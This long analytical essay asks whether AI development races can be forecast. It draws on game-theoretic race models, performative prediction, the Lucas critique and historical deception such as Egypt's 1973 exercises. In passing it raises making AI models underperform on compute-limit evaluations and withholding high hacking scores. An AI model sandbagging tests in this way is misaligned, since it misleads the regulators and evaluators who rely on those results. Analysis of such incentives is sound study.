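Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the outcomes this way because they think racing raises the risks of preventive war and of losing control of AI, winning may not bring domination, and one state's racing makes the other more likely to race. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. Their conclusion is about what is in a state's interest, but a forecaster needs to know what its leaders believe is in its interest. Leaders who hold the four beliefs that favour racing will race even if those beliefs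 are wrong.

### An example with two states

Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and both think that racing by either of them brings a probability r of catastrophe, which would leave them both with nothing. The payoffs are invented:

- if both pause, each gets 3;
- a state that races alone gets 4(1 − r), and the one that paused gets 1(1 − r);
- if both race, each gets 2(1 − r).

A state always does better by racing if its rival races, since 2(1 − r) is more than 1(1 − r). If its rival pauses, it does better by racing only when 4(1 − r) is more than 3, which means r is below 0.25. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium when r is below 0.25, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is above 0.25, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which one the states will choose.

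Whether pausing is the better bet for a state depends on how much it trusts its rival to pause. If the state thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is the better bet when q is greater than (1 − r)/(3r).

| Perceived risk r | Payoff from racing alone (a mutual pause pays 3) | Trust needed before pausing is the better bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | no amount is enough |
| 0.30 | 2.8 | 78% |
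| 0.40 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 22% |

Now suppose that r has been about 0.1 for ten years and both states have raced throughout. One forecaster thinks the governments would race in any circumstances. Another thinks they would pause tomorrow if they were more worried and could trust each other. Both theories predict ten years of racing with equal confidence, so by Bayes' rule neither those years nor more like them should change anyone's mind about which is right. If r then rises to 0.3, a persistence forecast would still be that both states race, but the long record behind it has no bearing on the new situation.

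The incentive modeller has an advantage here, but a smaller one than one might hope. The modeller knows from the model to watch r, and that something could change when r is at 0.25, but not whether anything will change.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

The two-player race mentioned earlier, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, is a more realistic version of the same idea (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). One state can be ahead of the other, and the outcome is uncertain. A state can pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, W is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win, and C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe win.

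For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds for C, at about 1.6 and 8.9. Whatever its rival does, a state races if C is below the first threshold and pauses if C is above the second. Between them, the states face a trust dilemma. If losing is only 70% as bad, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, the laggard needs a higher C than the leader before it will pause, and in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

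The result depends mostly on the assumptions that a catastrophe can be worse than a safe win is good, and that governments must either pause or race. A government in this model has to accept the whole 15% or none of it, whereas a team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can always cut its precautions a little further.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the national AI safety institutes that followed. This is decent evidence that people are more worried, but it doesn't show whether any government's C is closer to 1 or to 9, which the prediction depends on. They acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

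### When catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He treats deploying very powerful AI as exercising an option, like an investor choosing when to make an irreversible investment. Risk and irreversibility are normally reasons to wait and learn more. The danger that a rival will move first is a reason to hurry, though a large enough potential catastrophe might seem to outweigh it.

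Tan's argument is that it won't, if the catastrophe hits everyone. In a stripped-down version, the state that deploys first gets a prize V with probability 1 − p and suffers a loss D with probability p. The other state gets a consolation prize S with probability 1 − p, and also suffers D with probability p. The advantage of going first is

[(1 − p)V − pD] − [(1 − p)S − pD] = (1 − p)(V − S).

The incentive to go first doesn't depend on D, so it would be the same whether D were a bad recession or human extinction. Increasing D only adds to the cases in which states deploy even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way won't slow anyone down, because they don't reduce the prize for winning.

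The D terms cancel because p is the same in both brackets. A state that holds back faces the same danger as one that goes ahead, since its rival will deploy anyway. If holding back instead lowered the chance of catastrophe from p to p′, (p − p′)D would stay in the sum, and a large enough D would stop the race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause does lower the risk, because a state that pauses might still win, and would win safely.

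So two models from the same year, both about two players and a shared catastrophe, predict opposite effects when people become more afraid. Tan notes a similar contrast with a RAND study in which the players choose before the race starts and can settle on restraint, whereas in his model the race is already under way. A forecaster using these models would therefore need to find out whether each government believes its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely, as well as how bad it thinks the catastrophe would be.

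### Whether rivals can see each other stop

In all these models, an actor that slows down risks that its rival won't do the same. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model firms that can watch each other and respond.

The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that advance until they stop for good. Further progress by the leader risks ending both firms' profits. When this risk is high compared with the profit from going on, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm can immediately see the other stop and knows the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. But a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational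 firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Firms in the second paper can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, add a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research progresses, and disaster is possible only when AI gets ahead of it. In the simplest case the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Then:

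- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace;
- if λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, the firms race if safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. At nine-tenths of that speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2 and the racing equilibrium disappears. A forecaster who watched only the firms would have missed the reason for the change. The result also differs from the two-state example, where mutual racing remains an equilibrium however high r is. Here a leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down on its own, so at some level of risk it is better off slowing even if its rival never does.

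The second paper also examines progress that firms keep secret until they deploy it. The longer the secrecy lasts, the bigger the lead a firm that cheats can build before the other firm notices. In the middle range of risk, secrecy beyond a certain length can therefore make a safe pace impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

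Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know least, but the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. When teams choose continually, each can see what its rival is doing and make its own restraint conditional on the rival's. Real developers choose continually, so the result for continual choice seems the better guide to them, provided that they can see each other's conduct and not just how close the race is. Even then, more visibility isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* describes cases of moderate trust where faster detection at first makes matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

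### What the modeller can't observe

Forecasters can see data centres and releases, but not payoffs. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm wants to slow down if its rivals do. They may be right, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. In the two-state example, a mutual pause is better for both states even when r is zero. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma could not truthfully say "if they had all stopped, I wouldn't carry on", but a company that meant to cheat would say it anyway.

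Beliefs are at least as hard to observe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem as a game. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, and its rival may attack first if it fears how the advantage will be used. Only the first state knows whether it would use the advantage against its rival, so it has to signal its restraint. A forecaster faces much the same problem as the rival, but with less intelligence about the first state.

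Multiple equilibria are another problem. If r is 0.3, the modeller can explain a pause by saying that the states must have trusted each other, and a race by saying that they must not have. Unless someone measured trust beforehand, the model fits either outcome, so neither counts as a success. A forecaster who turns "either is possible" into 50% every time will also do worse than the persistence forecast unless breaks are common.

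Finally, most of these models treat a state or a company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation, and mention that an American government must also consider a presidential election every four years. A pause might be in the country's interest but lose the president the votes of people who work in data centres.

### How the modellers reply

One reply is that there are principled ways to choose between equilibria. Han and colleagues use risk dominance, the rule behind their second threshold. It selects the option that does better against a rival who is equally likely to make either choice. In the two-state example, it predicts that the states race until r reaches 0.4 and pause after that. This is an improvement, because a forecaster could test that prediction. But the rule amounts to assuming that q is 50%, and two governments with decades of rivalry may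 start well below that. If q were 22%, they wouldn't switch to pausing until r reached 0.6.

Another approach is to prove what holds in every equilibrium instead of predicting a single outcome. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that rational firms with perfect visibility always stop somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and the point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to. In several of their examples the two points are close together, so it hardly matters which equilibrium the firms are in. These bounds are only as reliable as the assumptions about visibility and rationality, and the same paper shows how much can go wrong without them.

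The modellers can also argue that forecasters should use the models to predict directions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety research, higher risk and more patient firms all make a safe pace easier to sustain, and longer secrecy makes it harder. Forecasters who don't know any of the payoffs can still watch those quantities, and raise their estimate of the probability of a slowdown when several move at once in a direction that favours a safe pace. The model would only have to give them a reason to go from 5% to 15%, rather than supply an absolute probability such as 50%. Developers did pause in 2026, so such forecasts can now be checked against at least one episode.

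This last reply is the most convincing because it requires the least from the models. But forecasters still have to estimate risk and trust from what actors say and do, and a state that wants its rival to pause has an incentive to appear trustworthy whether or not it plans to pause itself.

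## The case that actors change when they are modelled

Unlike a hurricane, a government or company can read a forecast of its own behaviour and then act differently. Some economists have argued since the 1920s that this makes the social world impossible to forecast with the methods that work on nature. The objection from strategic adaptation is a version of their argument. Later work in mathematics and economics shows that the argument needs more assumptions than it first appears to.

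### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Better statistics couldn't solve this problem, because it came from people responding to the forecast.

Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing by train to Dover and the Continent with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Holmes plans to go to Dover, Moriarty will look for him there, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should go to Dover, and so on. In a 1935 essay, which Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) quotes in translation, Morgenstern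 wrote that this chain could "never be broken by an act of knowledge", but only by an arbitrary decision, which the other person would then have to foresee.

Morgenstern later helped to find a way out. He and the mathematician John von Neumann treated the chase as a game and gave Moriarty these payoffs (Holmes's are the same with the signs reversed):

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
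|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

The −50 is for letting Holmes escape to the Continent. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* points out that the numbers are subjective but determine the best strategies once they are chosen.

If either man is certain to choose a particular station, the other can exploit it, so both should choose at random. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability x. His average payoff is 100x − 50(1 − x) if Holmes goes there, and 100(1 − x) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when x = 0.6, and Moriarty then averages 40 whatever Holmes does. By the same calculation, Holmes should go to Dover with probability 0.4, so they meet 48% of the time.

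Holmes could now let Moriarty read his probabilities, because Moriarty would still average 40 at either station. A public forecast that Holmes has a 40% chance of going to Dover therefore stays correct after it is published. But it is nearly useless, because its average Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster who knew nothing would get by saying 50%.

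Holmes has to be unpredictable because any gain for Moriarty is a loss for Holmes, but AI developers and states are only sometimes in that position. A developer that needs lenders and customers usually wants them to know what it will do next. A state in a trust dilemma that hopes for a mutual pause wants its rival to predict correctly that it will pause.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument against the large statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Historically, one tended to be low when the other was high, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

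Suppose that unemployment is 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what firms expected, and that firms have always expected 2%. In the historical data, unemployment is then 6% minus half of inflation. An economist who fits a line to that data will predict that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%. The prediction would hold only until firms came to expect 6% inflation. Unemployment would then return to 5%, with inflation still at 6%.

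Lucas's conclusion was narrower than Morgenstern's. The firms in this example have the same aims throughout, and a model that included their expectations would have predicted what happened. The critique is therefore a reason to do what incentive modellers already do, which is to model preferences, technology and constraints instead of past correlations.

The firms reacted to inflation, which the government had raised because of the economist's model, and not to the model itself. Something similar could happen if a government found that AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute were usually dangerous, and regulated only those. Developers would have a reason to train just below the limit, as chip makers have designed chips to fit just inside American export rules. The old relationship between compute and danger would then weaken.

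### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) states the general problem mathematically. In its example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, such as the weight the bank's model puts on income. Ordinary statistics assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model the forecaster uses. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results when people act on the model with settings θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its performative risk is its average error on the data that it helps to produce:

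PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

The forecaster publishes the model, people react to it, and when the forecaster refits it to the new data, the model's parameters stay the same.

A simple version of the paper's coin-tossing example shows how a forecaster might reach a stable forecast. In this version, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p when the forecast is p. A forecaster who starts with 70% sees heads 74% of the time, changes the forecast to 74%, sees heads 74.8% of the time, and soon settles at 75%, where the forecast matches how often heads comes up.

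Refitting doesn't always settle like this. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues requires ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the settings change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how quickly its slope changes with the data. Roughly, the proof applies only if people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model.

The bank can refit its model on thousands of loans, but someone forecasting pauses by AI developers has only a handful of pauses to learn from. The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, but a developer that has seen what happened after the last forecast may react differently to the next one.

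### Public forecasts that come true anyway

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern. They argued that a forecaster can in principle allow for how people will react to a forecast, and publish a number that will still be right after everyone has read it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. Let R(p) be the true chance of an event after someone announces the forecast p. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If R is continuous (has no jumps), the difference must be zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. At that point, called a fixed point, the forecast equals the true chance.

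For example, suppose a developer's chance of pausing is 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the chance a forecaster publicly announces. A higher forecast might make the developer less likely to pause because it would rather leave pausing to others and takes the forecast as a sign that people already regard it as cautious. If the forecaster privately and correctly thinks the chance is 0.6 and announces that number, the chance falls to 0.3. Announcing 0.3 instead would make it 0.45. But if the forecaster announces 0.4, the chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, which matches the forecast.

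The proof shows that such a number exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Trial and error works here because each correction halves the error, so the announcements go from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on towards 0.4. If the developer reacted more strongly, so that the true chance was 1 − 1.2p (or zero where that is negative), the correct announcement would be about 0.45, but the same procedure would go from 0.6 to 0.28 to 0.66 to 0.20, moving further from 0.45 each time.

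The reply also depends on the true probability of a pause varying continuously with the announced probability, p. Suppose that the developer pauses with probability 0.9 if p is below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. Then no announcement is correct, because the true probability can only be 0.9 or 0.1, and announcing either one produces the other.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that even in such cases a forecaster can be right on average by randomising. If the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability, the developer pauses half the time, which is close to the average forecast of 0.495. But these forecasts would be as uninformative as the one about Holmes. Their Brier score is about 0.25, while someone who heard the announcement and knew how the developer responds to it could privately get 0.09. Perdomo shows that a forecast can pass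 every such test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

Jumps may matter less in practice, because forecasters rarely know exactly where the jumps are. If a forecaster thinks the developer's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and announces 0.5, the threshold is as likely to be above the announcement as below it. The forecaster's probability of a pause is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the announcement.

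A public forecast can be correct even if the actor reacts to it, contrary to what Morgenstern thought. But his critics' solution requires the forecaster to know both what the actor would have done without a forecast and how it responds to one. Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to forecasts.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted event less likely, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well. Another model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies.

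If we judge the models only by what happened, the one that helped the patient looks wrong and the one that may have led to the patient's death looks right. The same could happen with AI forecasts. If a forecaster warned that a developer would abandon its safety promises, and the developer then kept them out of shame, the warning would be counted as wrong.

Self-fulfilling forecasts count against the view that modelling people makes them harder to predict. Traders in financial options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, adopted a formula for what options should cost. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes work by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on this case. In their account, the formula "made itself true" because traders who knew about it changed their behaviour, which moved market prices closer to those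 the formula gave.

A self-fulfilling forecast can also have several correct values. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

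so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be exactly right. If the newspaper starts a little below 60% and keeps correcting its forecast to match the true probability, it will drift down to 10%. If it starts a little above, it will drift up to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average Brier score of 0.09, so accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the one that spares the bank.

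Scoring can even reward forecasters for being wrong. In the coin example, the stable forecast of 75% has an average Brier score of 0.188. Announcing 83% raises the chance of heads to only 77%, but the score improves to 0.183 because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any scoring rule that normally rewards honesty, there are situations with exactly one correct forecast in which a different forecast scores better.

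Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that forecasters do best by being too extreme if people's responses move the true probability towards the forecast. They do best by being too moderate if confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because everyone expects a win. Random audits with penalties reduce misreporting in Chan's model, but the auditor would need an independent estimate of the true probability.

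### What the objection needs

An actor's response to a forecast can make it fail only if the actor knows the forecast, cares about it, can change course in time, and would lose little by changing.

A standard model of how people respond to predictions accounts for both how much an actor cares and how hard it is to change. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) assumes that someone in situation z who learns of a model moves to whichever situation z′ gives the largest value of B(z′) − c(z, z′), where B is the benefit of being there and c is the cost of moving. In a simple case, the benefit is b for each unit of change and the cost is ½m times the square of the change, so the actor changes by b/m. An actor that doesn't care has b = 0 and stays where it is, and doubling m halves the response.

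For AI developers and states, the four conditions hold to different degrees for different kinds of conduct. These are rough judgements:

| Conduct | Knows the forecast | Cares about it | Can change in time | Finds it cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds data centres | yes | a little | not for a year or two | no |
| A developer postpones a release or training run | usually | sometimes | yes | depends on its lead |
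| A developer takes tests that determine its compute limit | yes | very much | yes | yes, unless auditors catch it |
| A state races or pauses | often only by guessing | yes, if the forecaster is a rival | sometimes | rarely |

An actor can work out a forecast it has never seen, as Holmes could with Moriarty's prediction. This is especially easy with a persistence forecast, because the actor only has to look at its own record. A forecaster with unusual data and a private model is harder to outguess. Keeping a forecast secret therefore helps investors and intelligence agencies, at least until they visibly act on it, but doesn't help a public debate.

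Most public forecasts of developers' conduct probably do not meet the second condition. If a blogger correctly predicts that a company will delay a model by a month, the company loses very little. Forecasters who assume a strategic response can therefore make their predictions worse. Many did so in the survey that Epoch AI analysed, when they expected developers to withhold high hacking scores.

Developers would care much more about the forecast if it had legal consequences, as it would under the regulatory plan from the AI Futures Project, which favours forecasting. An easy response would be to make their models underperform on tests. This is the clearest case for the objection that actors change when they are modelled.

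The objection is much weaker against forecasts of construction, because the contracts are hard to escape. Forecasts of pauses and releases fall in between. A company can easily order a delay, but it may lose first place if its lead is short. It would be odd to take that risk just to prove a forecaster wrong, but a company might take it if investors or regulators were about to act on the forecast.

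States are harder to judge. A government has little reason to care about an academic's estimate of the chance of a pause, but good reason to care about a rival government's. It usually can't read that estimate, so its position is closer to that of Holmes and Moriarty, who each had to guess what the other expected. A state that plans to attack wants its rival to guess wrong, while one that wants a mutual pause does not. A state may also change course slowly if it needs a new law, and quickly if it needs only an order from the president.

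### Do the people being modelled read the forecasts?

At least some of the people being modelled encounter the models. In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. Some players in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises also come from the companies and policy circles that the project models.

The project is open about wanting to influence events. It published *AI 2027* partly to start a debate about how to steer towards a better future, and it has since proposed regulations meant to slow the race it described. Its researchers would presumably be pleased if reading the scenario led people to avoid its worse ending.

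None of this shows that a forecast has changed what an AI developer or a government did. MacKenzie distinguishes between a model that people use, one that changes their behaviour when they use it, and one that changes their behaviour in a way that makes the world more like the model. The fact that Vance has read *AI 2027* doesn't show even that he used it.

It is hard to show that a forecast has changed an actor's behaviour. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when data can reveal a prediction's effect on its outcome. If the forecaster always makes the same prediction from the same evidence, researchers generally cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the evidence. For example, a government might slow AI down after an alarming forecast because of the forecast, or because of the test results that alarmed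 the forecaster. Random variation in the predictions would help, but it is not practical to give randomly chosen governments different versions of a forecast like *AI 2027*.

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by making their forecasts conditional, as the AI Futures Project now does by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If readers respond by slowing it down, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because its assumption no longer holds.

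### Can predicting a race help to cause one?

In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race was dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could encourage developers and states to cut corners. Han, Pereira and colleagues made a similar point about claims that human-level AI is close.

In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described something like this. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, had probably done more than anyone else to speed up its development. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in such AI, helped DeepMind to raise money early on, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he had helped to make that decision. If he was right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped to speed up work on the kind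 of AI they were meant to prevent.

Theory makes it plausible that a forecast can change what actors do. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies groups whose members can each give something up to help prevent a shared disaster, which becomes a risk if too few of them contribute. For example, there might be three developers, at least two of which must slow down. If they all believe a forecast that nobody will slow down, none does, because one developer can't prevent the disaster alone. If they believe a forecast that the first two will slow down, each of those two knows that its own restraint is needed, and both slow down as long as each would lose less by doing so than it would expect to lose from the added risk of disaster.

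Both forecasts would be perfectly accurate. But Góis and colleagues prove that in a simple version of their model, a forecaster that keeps revising its forecast to match what people last did will probably lead the group to fail. Their paper isn't about AI, and this result assumes that everyone trusts the forecaster completely, which no one forecasting AI development can count on.

The two-state example from the previous section suggests when a forecast of a race would matter. If the perceived risk of catastrophe is 0.1, both states race regardless of how much they trust each other, so the forecast has no effect. At 0.4, each state does better to pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. If a widely believed forecast of a race lowers both states' estimates of that likelihood from 55% to 45%, they switch from pausing to racing, and the forecast appears correct even though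 it caused the race. Vance's interview shows how much such estimates can matter. When asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

A scenario such as *AI 2027* could push a government both towards racing and towards pausing, because it describes a race and how badly the race might end. Suppose that before reading it, a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the chance that its rival would pause at 60%. It races, because at that level of risk it would pause only if it were at least 78% confident that its rival would too. The scenario raises its estimate of the risk to 40%, which lowers the confidence it needs to 50%, but also makes it trust its rival less. If its confidence falls to 55%, the government pauses because it read a forecast of a race. If its confidence falls to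 45%, it keeps racing.

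## The case that decisive conduct is hidden or staged

Developers and states often gain by hiding a plan from rivals, regulators or investors, or by showing them one they don't have. A forecaster who relies on what these actors show can be fooled even if the actors never hear of the forecast and are trying to fool someone else.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), divided the evidence that states give one another into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning rests on convention, such as a promise or the recall of an ambassador. A liar can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is conduct that observers believe to be tied to what the actor can do or means to do, which makes it hard to fake. A developer's pledge to be careful is a signal in this sense, and its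 electricity consumption is an index. (The costly signals discussed earlier are closer to Jervis's indices, despite the name.)

An index is reliable only while actors would lose more than they gain by faking it. They gain more as observers rely more heavily on that one index. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England and broadcast fake radio traffic for it, because German intelligence used radio traffic to locate armies.

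James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rivals so rarely make honest statements to each other. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A would win a war 60% of the time, and each state would lose 15 by fighting. War is then worth 45 to A and 25 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 45 and 75.

But only B knows what war would cost it. If the true cost is 35, war is worth just 5 to B, and A could demand 95. B would therefore claim that its cost was 15 even if it was 35, so A learns nothing from the claim. A does best to demand 95 if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that B's cost is 35. If B's cost is actually 15, they fight a war that neither wanted. Talking more wouldn't help, because B would always have the same reason to lie.

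B gains here by looking tougher than it is. A state planning a surprise attack gains by looking weaker, since its rival would prepare if it knew of the plan. AI developers have both motives. Investors like to hear that research is speeding up, but regulators may impose limits if they hear it, and rivals would like to know how the developers did it.

### Egypt's exercises

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had a behavioural model of Egypt called "the Concept". According to this model, Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields, and missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities. Syria would not attack without Egypt. The model was correct for a time, and it was based on excellent sources, including Ashraf Marwan, an aide to President Anwar Sadat and the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor.

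In October 1972 Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. He gave up on retaking all of Sinai by force. His army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land protected by its anti-aircraft missiles, and leave the rest to diplomacy. This plan didn't require the aircraft that Israeli analysts were waiting for.

Egypt then made its preparations look routine. It called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in 1973. That spring Israel took expensive precautions against an attack, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought one unlikely. No attack came, which made Zeira and the Concept look better. In October, Egypt hid its final build-up inside an annual exercise, announced that officers could take leave for a pilgrimage to Mecca, and had soldiers fish and swim in view of the Israeli posts.

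By then an exercise on the canal was about as likely if Egypt planned war as if it didn't, so seeing one should not have changed anyone's estimate of the probability of war. Other evidence was much harder to stage. On 4 and 5 October, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Suppose an evacuation like this had a 60% chance if war was coming and a 5% chance otherwise. An analyst who had put the probability of war at 2% should then have raised it to about 20%, easily enough to justify calling up reserves. On 5 October Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. Marwan warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London that night, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

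Sadat may not have known the details of the Concept, and he didn't need to, because a general who wants surprise will make his preparations look like exercises whoever is watching. But the deception worked as well as it did because the analysts already had a theory that explained away the evidence that didn't fit it. They had a source close to the president and photographs of the build-up, and they used the theory to interpret both.

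### The missing physicists

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh early in 1942. Two years before, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American researchers on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on the subject.

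Flyorov concluded that the United States had made fission research secret because it was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. American physicists had indeed agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on fission. The Soviet government restarted its own uranium research in the autumn after his letter, but spies in Britain had also told it about Western plans, so historians can't credit the decision to Flyorov alone.

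His inference worked because he knew what the journals should have contained. Fission was the most exciting subject in physics, and its specialists had been publishing constantly. Even so, he could infer from their silence only that a project probably existed, not how big it was or when it would succeed. The Americans could also have fooled him by continuing to publish dull papers on fission, which is roughly what Egypt did with its exercises.

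Silence from AI developers is less revealing, partly because so many of them have gone quiet about the same things, for ordinary commercial reasons as well as strategic ones. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when silence reveals what an actor is hiding. Suppose developers' safety records are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can prove its score for free. If all of them keep quiet, the public assumes an average of 50, so every developer above 50 discloses its score. The public then assumes that the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 disclose theirs, and so on until only the worst have a reason to stay silent.

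Now suppose that proving a score lowers a developer's payoff by 30, because the proof gives useful information to rivals. A developer with a score of t gains from proving it only if t − 30 is more than t/2, the average score of the developers that stay silent, so t must be above 60. Developers with scores from 0 to 60 therefore stay silent, and a forecaster can't tell a bad one from a fairly good one.

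### What AI developers don't show

Outsiders can't see how a developer divides its computing power between training, experiments and customers, which models it has trained but not released, or how fast its research is going.

The time between finishing a model and releasing it has varied widely. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In early 2026, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog guessed that the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after the developers' own staff, and someone who was apparently one of the project's authors agreed. By that autumn, the guess no longer fitted Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased models there. One had finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October, so the oldest had been ready for at least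 three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. METR also found a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

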